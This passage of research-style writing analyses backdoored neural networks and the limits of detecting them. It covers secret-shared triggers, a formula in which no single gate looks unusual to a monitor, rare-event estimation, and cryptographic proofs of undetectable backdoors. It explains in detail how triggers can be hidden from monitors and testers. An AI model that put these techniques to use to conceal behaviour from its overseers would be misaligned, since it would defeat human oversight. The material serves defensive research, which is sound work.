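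Flipping any one share flips b, so an adversary can set b with a single change. Starting from 011, for example, it can reach "met" by changing any one share, without knowing what the shares mean. The change must raise a share that is at 0 and lower one that is at 1, so its direction depends on the input. A latent adversary can choose the direction for each input, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

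Voting has the opposite effect. Suppose the network stores nine copies of b and produces the payload if at least five of them are 1. A reader can recover b from any single copy, but changing the result may take five changes, which have a combined Euclidean length of √5, or about 2.2. A search that changes one copy at a time has no effect on the result until the fifth change. With 999 copies, it would take 500 changes with a combined length of about 22.

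This assumes that the network computes each copy separately. If it makes one decision and then copies it nine times, the adversary can change that decision a layer earlier. A network could also combine the two tricks by splitting each of nine independently computed copies into three shares. The resulting 27 values would be hard to read, and setting the decision would still take five changes.

The network eventually has to act on b. If later layers reassemble b first, one layer holds it as a single plain value, and the adversary can attack there. But cryptographers know how to carry out whole computations on shares and reassemble only the answer, so in principle b could stay split until just before the output. An adversary that waits until then must edit the last layer, where such edits also work on harmless models.

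### A formula in which no gate looks unusual

A network can defeat a monitor without any random-looking shares. Consider a monitor that watches every gate in a logical formula and raises an alarm if some gate receives a combination of values that it rarely receives on random inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a counterexample that Thomas Read found. Its inputs are bits, two variables written side by side mean "and", and ∨ means "or". With four inputs, the clean formula is

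f = x₄x₃

and the backdoored one is

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is, which leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. So f* differs from f only on the input (1,1,1,0), where f outputs 0 and f* outputs 1.

The formula has six gates, and the third outputs w = (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂. The table lists the pair of values each gate receives on the input (1,1,1,0) and how many of the 16 possible inputs give it the same pair.

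| Gate | Receives on (1,1,1,0) | Inputs giving the same pair | Inputs giving the gate's rarest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ or x₄x₂ | 1, 0 | 6 | 2 |
| (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂) and x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| w or x₄x₃ | 1, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (w ∨ x₄x₃) and x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |

On the one input that sets off the payload, every gate receives a pair of values that it receives on at least a quarter of all inputs, so no individual gate receives an unusual pair.

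The same holds for longer formulas, although the satisfying input becomes rarer as the number of inputs n grows. The formula proceeds in stages, and stage k computes wₖ = (wₖ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₖ)xₖ, starting from w₁ = x₁. If xₙ is 0, wₖ is 1 only when x₁ to xₖ are all 1, which almost never happens for large k. If xₙ is 1, wₖ equals xₖ, which is 1 half the time. Every wire is therefore often 1 on the half of inputs where xₙ is 1, and this hides the rare case.

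This also explains why every gate receives every pair of values with probability at least 1/8. The gate that combines xₙ and xₖ receives two independent coin flips, so each of its pairs has probability 1/4. At the other two gates in a stage, all pairs but one can occur when xₙ is 1 and at most two more coin flips, xₖ and xₖ₋₁, have the right values, which has probability at least ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The exception is the pair at the stage's last gate in which xₖ is 1 and the other value is 0. This pair requires xₙ = 0, xₖ = 1 and wₖ₋₁ = 0. Since wₖ₋₁ is 0 at least half the time when xₙ is 0, its probability is also at least 1/8.

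Christiano and colleagues point out that multiplying out the formula exposes the trigger. The result contains the product x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which equals 1 on the satisfying input but has only a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of equalling 1 on a random input. For n = 40 that chance is about one in 550 billion, so any monitor would notice when it happened. As a possible defence, they suggest rewriting formulas before monitoring them. This works here because ordinary algebra is enough to reveal the trigger.

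### Setting the wire

Christiano and colleagues use the formula only as an obstacle to monitoring. Their paper does not calculate what happens when a tester sets a wire instead, but the calculation is short. The wire w is 1 on 6 of the 16 inputs, so a value of 1 is not unusual. On the harmless input (0,1,1,0), w is 0 and both formulas output 0. If the tester forces w to 1, the rest of f* computes (1 ∨ 0) × 1 = 1, which is the deviant output.

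The tester can copy w = 1 from an ordinary run on (0,1,1,1) into the run on (0,1,1,0), which is enough to produce the trigger state. In the factoring network, by contrast, no run that testers could make produced c = 1. The trigger state here is the combination w = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. Each value is common, but only the satisfying input produces all three together in an ordinary run. A monitor that watches gates one at a time will therefore miss the trigger state, but someone can still produce it by recombining values from different runs.

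Success doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, though. Deleting x₁ from f* leaves ((x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃, which agrees with f on every input and is therefore clean, though redundant. Forcing the same wire to 1 on (0,1,1,0) makes this formula output 1 as well. As with the hidden pathways discussed earlier, the edit produces a state that no input could produce. To tell the two formulas apart, the tester has to find out whether w can ever be 1 while x₄ is 0.

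With four bits, that is easy to check. It gets harder if each of x₁ to xₙ₋₁ records whether one binary digit of a product pq matches the corresponding digit of RSA-2048 (with enough leading zeros to cover any product), and xₙ is some everyday feature of the text. Many of the individual matches are common, but if p and q must be whole numbers greater than 1, only the true factors make all of them hold at once. A tester can still force the last wire and see the deviant output, but can't give an example of a real input that does the same. The tester would have to get evidence for that by tracing the wire back to the digit comparisons.

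A monitor could also check pairs of values rather than single gates. In Read's formula, it would detect that the late wires are almost never 1 when xₙ is 0. But three shares defeat a monitor that checks only pairs, and the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size. A layer of 768 activations, the width of the smallest GPT-2, has about 295,000 pairs and 75 million triples.

### From formulas to networks

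Many interpretability researchers think of a language model's continuous activations as sums of features, each of which adds its own direction. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition can mix a trigger state with ordinary features, which hinders reading the state more than setting it.

Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. If a trigger feature has strength 1 and 100 unrelated features are also active at strength 1, their overlaps add noise of about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36 to any reading of the trigger. With 1,000 active features, the noise exceeds the signal. But an edit of length 1 still switches the trigger on, just as it would if the feature had its own neuron. That edit changes the reading of each other feature by only about 0.036.

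Finding the direction is the harder part. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a list of feature directions from samples of a model's activations by trying to reconstruct each sample from a few of those directions. The Alignment Research Center points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the samples probably contain none, so the list may lack the features that matter. It sketches an alternative that uses no samples and instead works out each layer's features from those of the layer before. This could in principle respond to events that nobody has observed. Even then, training would favour features that describe typical behaviour, and a feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary text. The centre considers how to choose a better training objective a major open question.

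A latent adversary doesn't need the list, as long as the payload's score gives it a slope to follow.

A feature doesn't have to be a single direction. Parulekar and Liu cite evidence on both sides. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found low-dimensional structure behind models' refusals. In 2026, Abdullaev and colleagues instead modelled activations as separate clusters and computed a different intervention for each input.

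For example, suppose a network stores the hour as a point on a circle of radius 1 and produces its payload at three o'clock. The usual steering vector is the three o'clock state minus the average of the other eleven. Adding it to the nine o'clock state gives a point about 0.09 from the centre, where no hour lies. A latent adversary can choose a different edit for each starting point, so it can reach three o'clock exactly, with an edit of length 0.52 from two o'clock or 2 from nine o'clock. A tester who tries only steering might therefore wrongly conclude that a curved feature has no trigger state.

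These calculations concern what a network could represent, and searching three features of a clock or a formula is far easier than searching a large model. Still, the calculations suggest that superposition and curvature, the kinds of mixing that researchers report in language models, hinder a latent adversary less than independent votes would.

### Estimating rare outputs from ordinary activations

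If a rare state is an unusual combination of common values, a tester might estimate how often the values combine without waiting to observe the combination. Wu and Hilton tried this when they compared methods for estimating the probabilities of rare next tokens. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. In each kind, every token was independent of the others.

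For each kind of text, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, and with that many runs plain sampling would miss most of the targets. They estimated the true probabilities by sampling about 4.3 billion texts. Parulekar and Liu note that a token at the bottom of the range would appear only about four times in that sample, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%.

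Two of the methods search for inputs that make the target likely. The first uses the model's gradients to favour tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately, then corrects the estimate for this bias. It can miss interactions between tokens, for example if the target only becomes likely when the last two tokens are the same. The second takes a random walk through whole texts, replacing one token at a time and favouring texts that give the target a high score. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones.

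The other two methods extrapolate from activations or scores. The simplest fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then reads off how often the gap should close. According to ARC, it did barely better than the best constant guess. The more interesting one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines pieces of ordinary activations, much as a tester could copy w from one run of Read's formula into another:

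1. Run the model on n random texts and save the activations just before the output scores.
2. Rescale them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and split every saved activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine each of the n parts with each of the n remainders, and count the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

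This makes more than four billion combinations from 65,000 texts. Sorting the parts lets a program count the successes for each remainder almost immediately, without testing the combinations one by one. Quadratic Logit Decomposition was the more accurate of the two extrapolation methods.

Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, mainly because their error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

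### What the recombination assumes

The method relies on the shape of the rare region, the set of activations that produce the target. The target is produced when its score is higher than every other token's, and near the output each comparison is a linear inequality. The region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. So for a given remainder, the parts that produce the target form a single unbroken range, and the shortest vector to the region is a sensible guide to where most of its probability lies.

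A trigger state deeper in the network may have no such shape. If a bit is split into three shares, the four "met" patterns sit at alternate corners of a cube, and the "not met" patterns sit at the other four. Any convex region that contains all four "met" patterns also contains their average, (½, ½, ½), which is also the average of the "not met" patterns. The shortest route to a "met" pattern leads to one corner and doesn't show where the other three are.

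The method also relies on the part and the remainder contributing about equally to the outcome. If an event with probability one in 100 million requires an unusual part and an unusual remainder, each with probability one in 10,000, then 65,000 texts will supply about six suitable examples of each. If the event depends on the part alone, recombination doesn't help, because the sample must already include a part that occurs once in 100 million texts.

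The assumption that the two pieces are independent matters most for Read's formula. Removing correlations doesn't guarantee independence, and the method tends to overestimate most for the rarest tokens. With n = 20, the last wire before the final stage is 1 about a quarter of the time, and the deviant output also needs xₙ₋₁ = 1 and xₙ = 0, so treating these values as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives 1/16. The true probability is one in 2²⁰, about 65,000 times lower. For the clean version without x₁, the estimate is also 1/16, but the true probability is zero. An estimator that accounted for how rarely the wire is 1 when xₙ is 0 would put both close to zero, so neither estimator distinguishes the backdoored formula from the clean one.

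Parulekar and Liu's own method samples from a fitted distribution instead of recombining pieces. The distribution gives extreme activations more weight than a bell curve does, because language models' activations contain large outliers. In tuning, versions that used a bell curve typically had about five times the error. But the method's default distribution still treats the rescaled activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the extreme activations it finds may not match any real text.

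Latent adversarial training relies on a cruder assumption of the same kind. ARC compares it to sampling from real activations with Gaussian noise added, equally strong in every direction. Limiting the Euclidean length of a change then amounts to ignoring changes that are too improbable under this noise. A fitted distribution, by contrast, allows a large change along a direction in which activations naturally vary a lot and penalises the same change elsewhere.

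### Statistics of larger groups

One way to relax the independence assumption is to track how activations vary together in groups of three or more. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do this for plain layered networks without attention in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They extend the layer-by-layer calculation described earlier, which tracks averages and correlations, to include statistics for these larger groups, without running any inputs through the network.

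They tested this on rare events in networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method kept its typical error below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

When a condition is split into shares, estimating how often it is met requires statistics for groups as large as the number of shares. Suppose the condition is never met on ordinary inputs, so that the three shares always contain an even number of 1s. An estimator that tracks only averages and pairs treats the shares as unrelated coin flips and estimates that the condition is met half the time. Tracking triples corrects the error. Wu and colleagues went up to groups of four, but a bit split into ten shares would need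 statistics for groups of ten, and a full table of those for 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ entries.

Their guarantees also cover only random weights. For trained networks, they suggest separating the structure that training has put into the weights, which includes any backdoor, from the randomness that remains. This would probably require access to the training history.

### When the estimate is right but useless

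Extrapolation can estimate how often a model produces an output even when no feasible search would find an input that causes it. ARC's example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ for the chance that a random input has that hash.

A former ARC researcher argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that such estimates will often be wrong for real-world events. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three together would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But if the same people write prompts of all three kinds, the true figure could be close to 2 × 10⁻⁴, because of the users rather than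 the model. ARC replies that an estimate only has to account for what the model has learned about such correlations. After a year at ARC, the researcher still could not explain what that standard requires.

RSA-2048 creates a different difficulty. Random text almost never contains the factors, so even a correct estimate of the payload's probability would be too small to help. A developer could train the model to lower that estimate, but the essay argues that such a small signal would be lost in noise and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If a latent adversary manages to set the trigger state, however, training penalises the payload in full, no matter how unlikely the factors are to appear in a prompt.

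## What do proofs about obfuscated and undetectable triggers establish?

Cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors, no efficient algorithm can tell a model that has one from a model that doesn't. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

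The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the dishonest company's models from an honest company's. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only submit inputs and look at outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight. Latent adversaries work on a model's internals, so they may still detect a backdoor that is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

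### A check that testers can switch on

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one is infeasible. The trigger condition "the input contains a valid signature" is therefore easy to check but infeasible to satisfy without the secret key, much like "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048".

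The company treats part of the input as a message, which includes one bit y, and another part as a signature. Its network runs the original classifier and a signature check in parallel. A switch at the end outputs the answer that y specifies if the signature is valid, and the classifier's answer otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input on which this network's output differs from the original's, even by reading the weights.

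But reading the weights does reveal the switch. The network passes it a bit s, which is 1 when the signature is valid. A tester can set s to 1 on any input and see that the output follows y. All four claims about the trigger state hold, as they did for unit c in the small factoring network. The 2022 paper does not try to hide the verification step, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) builds such a backdoor next to an image classifier and leaves the white-box case to future work.

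Further training on ordinary inputs may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent cannot change it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs the majority answer. A change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and every gradient is zero. The zero gradients also give a latent adversary that uses gradient descent no direction to follow, but an adversary that reads the network and sets s in two of the three copies succeeds immediately.

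### A trigger that flips every feature

The white-box construction has no verification step. It applies to a simple kind of classifier with one hidden layer, which computes m features of the input x:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of random weights, bᵢ is a random shift, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. Training keeps the features fixed and fits only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier outputs the sign of the sum of wᵢφᵢ(x).

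An honest trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ falls very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or −0.5. To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns. An odd number of half-turns negates a cosine, so φᵢ(x + k) ≈ −φᵢ(x) for every feature, and the answer flips.

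For example, suppose three features have values 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1, and output weights 1, −1 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the answer is "yes". Adding the key changes the features to −0.5, 0.8 and −0.1, so the sum becomes −1.5 and the answer is "no".

The backdoored weights clump into evenly spaced bands along the direction of k instead of forming a smooth bell curve. To notice this, someone who doesn't know the direction would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't feasibly solve those. The dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor by running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers.

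Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard numerical libraries for Python, which shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. Their model contains no comparison with the key, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. A handful of such tests is much weaker evidence than a proof covering every efficient test.

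### Setting the flipped features by hand

A tester without the key can put this network into its trigger state by multiplying every feature by −1. This flips the answer, as a triggered input would. But the same edit flips the answer of every clean model of this type, because negating every term of a sum reverses its sign. All four claims about the trigger state hold here (it exists, has a one-line description, is easy to find and produces the payload), yet a tester can't tell from setting it whether the model has a backdoor.

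Measuring the smallest edit that flips the answer doesn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. That edit moves the features along the output weights, and it is at most half as long as the full reversal. Its length is easy to compute from the weights, so if it tended to differ between clean and backdoored models, measuring it would be an efficient detector, which the proof rules out.

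The backdoored and honestly trained models differ in the step from input to features. In the backdoored model, a small change to the input reverses every feature, an effect the honest trainer did nothing to create. A latent adversary that edits the features acts after that step, so its edits bypass the only part of the network the attacker tampered with.

This backdoor is a poor example of a trigger that testers cannot produce, though. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Testers can therefore flip the answer even though they can't find k. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attack can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The construction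 shows that the weights can hide whether a trainer planted a backdoor, but not that they can hide bad behaviour that testers cannot produce without the key.

### Triggers with no unusual state

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor without that weakness. Their networks begin with a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers don't greatly stretch or shrink differences. The trainer picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every entry but barely changes the first layer's output. The attacker can therefore give the network a very different input and get nearly the same final output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, and the attacker's advantage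 grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

In this case, a latent adversary has no distinctive trigger state to look for. After the first layer, the triggered input x + z produces almost the same activations as x, which a tester can produce by running x.

The proof also holds against detectors with unlimited computing power. The weights of honest and backdoored networks follow distributions that differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input and m is the length of the first layer's output. This is 5% if n is 400 times m. A detector with unlimited time could find a suitable z by trying every possibility, but that would not show that the trainer planted it, because a random matrix very probably has suitable z's anyway.

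Researchers have also tried to extend the guarantees to ordinary image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues start from a direction that a clean classifier already has in its activations, which leads from one class it has learned to recognize to another. The attacker strengthens that direction's effect on the output and computes a pattern that pushes the activations along it when added to an image.

The same patterns often fool the clean network too. In one model, a pattern meant to turn cars into trucks worked on 95% of images in the backdoored network and 91% in the clean one. The gap was much wider for a pair of blood cell types, at 89% and 0%. Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for a class reachable by an unusually small change to the input, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of model and classes. The earlier results on image classifiers, in which the backdoor's target class did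 stand out in this way, may therefore not extend to other backdoors. But Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, and a better method than Neural Cleanse might still detect it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a qualified proof for pre-trained classifiers. The method hides a faint signal in the weights and covers it with random noise. The proof shows that the resulting model is infeasible to distinguish from a copy of the original with only the noise added, assuming that a faint pattern in a few coordinates of high-dimensional data is infeasible to detect. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that flags it is making a mistake. That is reasonable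 if the detector is meant only to find planted triggers, but a buyer who was promised unmodified weights could still treat the noise as suspicious.

### A game that favours the defender

Christiano and colleagues, whose paper contains Read's formula, study an easier task for the defender. Instead of judging a model as a whole, the defender receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The game has four steps:

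1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

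The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw as many sample inputs as time allows. By contrast, testers of a model whose trigger depends on RSA-2048 have no triggering input to examine.

The attacker must not know the trigger, x*, when choosing f. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

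When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chance of success depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule outputs yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. Rules of the form "yes if x lies between two limits" have VC dimension 2.

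In a class with a low VC dimension, a function's values on some inputs largely determine its values on others, so a defender can check an input by predicting the function's output from its outputs elsewhere. If the attacker may alter a fraction ε of inputs, the defender takes about 1/(5ε) samples from the function, few enough that they probably miss every altered input, and predicts the output from them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the function's actual output differs from the majority prediction. In the proof sketch, this fails with probability of about 15 times the VC dimension times ε, which is 0.00015 if the VC dimension is 10 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. No strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

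The prediction step may take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised model of computation where every program can query the same random function.

### Why decision trees can't hide a trigger

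Decision trees show how a defender can use the way a function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, going left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can defend the whole class of decision trees just by checking the depth of that leaf.

Suppose the clean and backdoored trees give different outputs on x*, which reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Any input that agrees with x* on every bit checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees also give different outputs on that input. Such inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on at most a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, then a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the leaves must be at depth 30 or more.

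In the clean tree, a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2⁻³⁰. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches any leaf that deep less than once in a million tries. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more, which takes one pass through the tree and no samples.

Testers without x* could even write down an input for each leaf, because the path to a leaf specifies the bits that an input needs to get there. A decision tree of manageable size therefore cannot contain a trigger condition that is infeasible to satisfy.

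Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) of manageable size. They leave open whether one exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length.

### Hiding one wrong answer

Those assumptions are that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

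Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that obfuscating their signature backdoor would not alone give white-box undetectability. Obfuscation's guarantee covers only circuits that compute the same function, and a backdoored model computes a different function from the original. The later proof avoids this problem by using a pseudorandom function F, which assigns every input x a bit F(K, x). These bits look random to anyone without the key K. The proof needs a version of F whose key the attacker can "puncture" at one input x*. The punctured key still computes every other bit, but someone who has only the punctured key can't efficiently predict F(K, x*).

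The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated circuit that computes F. The backdoored function contains the punctured key and, for x*, a stored answer opposite to the correct one. With 256-bit inputs, the two functions differ on one input out of 2²⁵⁶. The proof goes from the clean case to the backdoored case in three small changes.

| What the defender receives | How the circuit answers on x* | Why nobody can detect the change from the row above |
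|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated circuit with the full key, and a random input | Correctly, using the key | (starting point) |
| The same circuit, and x* | Correctly, using the key | x* is also a random input |
| Obfuscated circuit with the punctured key and the correct bit stored for x*, and x* | Correctly, using the stored bit | Both circuits compute the same function, so the obfuscator's guarantee applies |
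| The same, but with the stored bit reversed, and x* | Wrongly, using the stored bit | Without the full key, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, and so does its opposite |

A defender that could tell the top row from the bottom row could also tell some pair of neighbouring rows apart. No efficient defender can do that, so none can win the game noticeably more than half the time, even though the defender has the trigger and can read the whole circuit.

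### What follows for latent adversaries

Christiano and colleagues don't discuss latent adversaries, but their theorem limits what such adversaries can detect. Suppose an efficient search edits a circuit's internal values, with any perturbation budget, and a program can check whether the search succeeded, for example by confirming that an edit within the budget changed the output. A defender could run this search and report a backdoor whenever it succeeds. If it succeeded on 90% of backdoored circuits and 40% of clean ones, the defender would win 75% of games, which contradicts the theorem. So the search must succeed about equally often on backdoored and clean circuits, averaged over the attacker's random choices.

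The theorem doesn't determine the common success rate. A search with a large budget might succeed on every circuit, and one with a small budget might fail on all of them. The theorem does rule out a backdoored circuit having a reliably shorter route to its payload that an efficient search can find. A trigger state certainly exists, since the defender has x* and can copy a whole layer from the run on x* into another run, but the defender can't tell that the copied state is a trigger state.

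The payload in this theorem is a single wrong bit, but a standard kind of argument using the same cryptographic tools also covers payloads that testers would recognise if they saw them, such as a plan for sabotage. The construction uses a program G that stretches an n-bit input into 2n bits that look random. It starts with a harmless circuit, adds the rule "if G(x) = v, output the sabotage plan", where v is a stored string of 2n bits, and obfuscates the result.

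Suppose the attacker picks a secret x* and stores v = G(x*). Then x* triggers the payload, and nobody else can feasibly find an input that does. If the attacker instead stores a completely random v, almost certainly no input satisfies the rule, because G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among 2²ⁿ possible strings. The circuit then never misbehaves, so it computes the same function as a harmless circuit that doesn't contain the plan. Once the attacker has padded the harmless circuit to the same size and obfuscated both, nobody can efficiently tell them apart. Nobody can efficiently tell a random v from G(x*) either, so the obfuscated circuit with a working payload is indistinguishable from the one that contains no plan.

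A latent adversary would have to extract the plan equally often from the backdoored circuit and the harmless one, and it could produce the plan from the harmless one only by chance. The backdoored circuit is close to an obfuscated version of Christiano's RSA-2048 model, and this result supports the forum reply that an obfuscated check could defeat a search through the model's internals. In such a circuit, findability fails for every perturbation budget.

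### How far the impossibility reaches

In these proofs the clean circuit is obfuscated too. Real testers would usually compare a suspicious model with ordinary networks, and a large obfuscated component would stand out even if nobody could work out what it did. Testers could reject any model that contains one. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues uses obfuscation to plant backdoors in neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits, and that obfuscators remain far from practical.

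The theorem also shows only that an attacker can build some circuits that hide a trigger, not that most circuits do or that training would produce one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies triggers that a model learns from its training data and finds that, for one family of conditions, defenders can reconstruct a moderately complex one from examples.

Extra information can also reveal a hidden backdoor. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original, unpunctured key could detect the backdoor by computing the correct bit for x* and comparing it with the circuit's output. They suggest that access to a model's training history might similarly help if ordinary training ever produced a hidden trigger.

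All of these guarantees except the purely statistical one depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Cryptographers have studied the lattice problems closely while setting standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. They wrote this before the December announcements about weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

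### Removing a backdoor without finding it

These theorems don't rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The developer applies the removal procedure to every model, and a good procedure does not harm a model that has no backdoor.

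The 2022 paper had already proposed averaging a model's answers over many copies of an input, each slightly altered by noise. If the trigger depends on a small, precise change, the noise destroys it. This would work against Christiano's RSA-2048 model, because one wrong digit in a factor disables the payload. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, for instance by encoding the factors with enough redundancy to correct the errors. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen target, so that averaging over them gives the wrong answer.

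*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids the neighbourhood by using an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, we pick a random number, say 80. We run the program on 37 + 80, then on 45 − 80, and finally on the sum of those two results. The correct answers are 17, 65 and 82. If errors in the three answers are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Even if someone has corrupted the program's answer to 37 + 45 in particular, this has little effect because the method almost never runs the program on that input.

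The paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input x*, each of which looks like an ordinary random input when taken alone. The defender queries the model at both points, extends the straight line through the two answers to estimate the answer at x*, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The model's answers at random points are almost certainly accurate, since poor accuracy there would show up in ordinary testing. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions, and the defender needs no fresh training data. However, the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers in proportion to the number of dimensions, although a refined version reduces this effect.

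Another method in the paper produces an entire clean model. It works when a few simple patterns in the input bits account for most of the correct answer, as they do for shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify those patterns, then estimates each pattern's weight from fresh data. The resulting model has almost the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor.

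These guarantees hold even if the model is untrusted, but only when the correct answers have a known, simple structure. Nobody has identified such a structure for the questions people ask language models, and the paper presents its results only as preliminary evidence that similar methods might work in practice.

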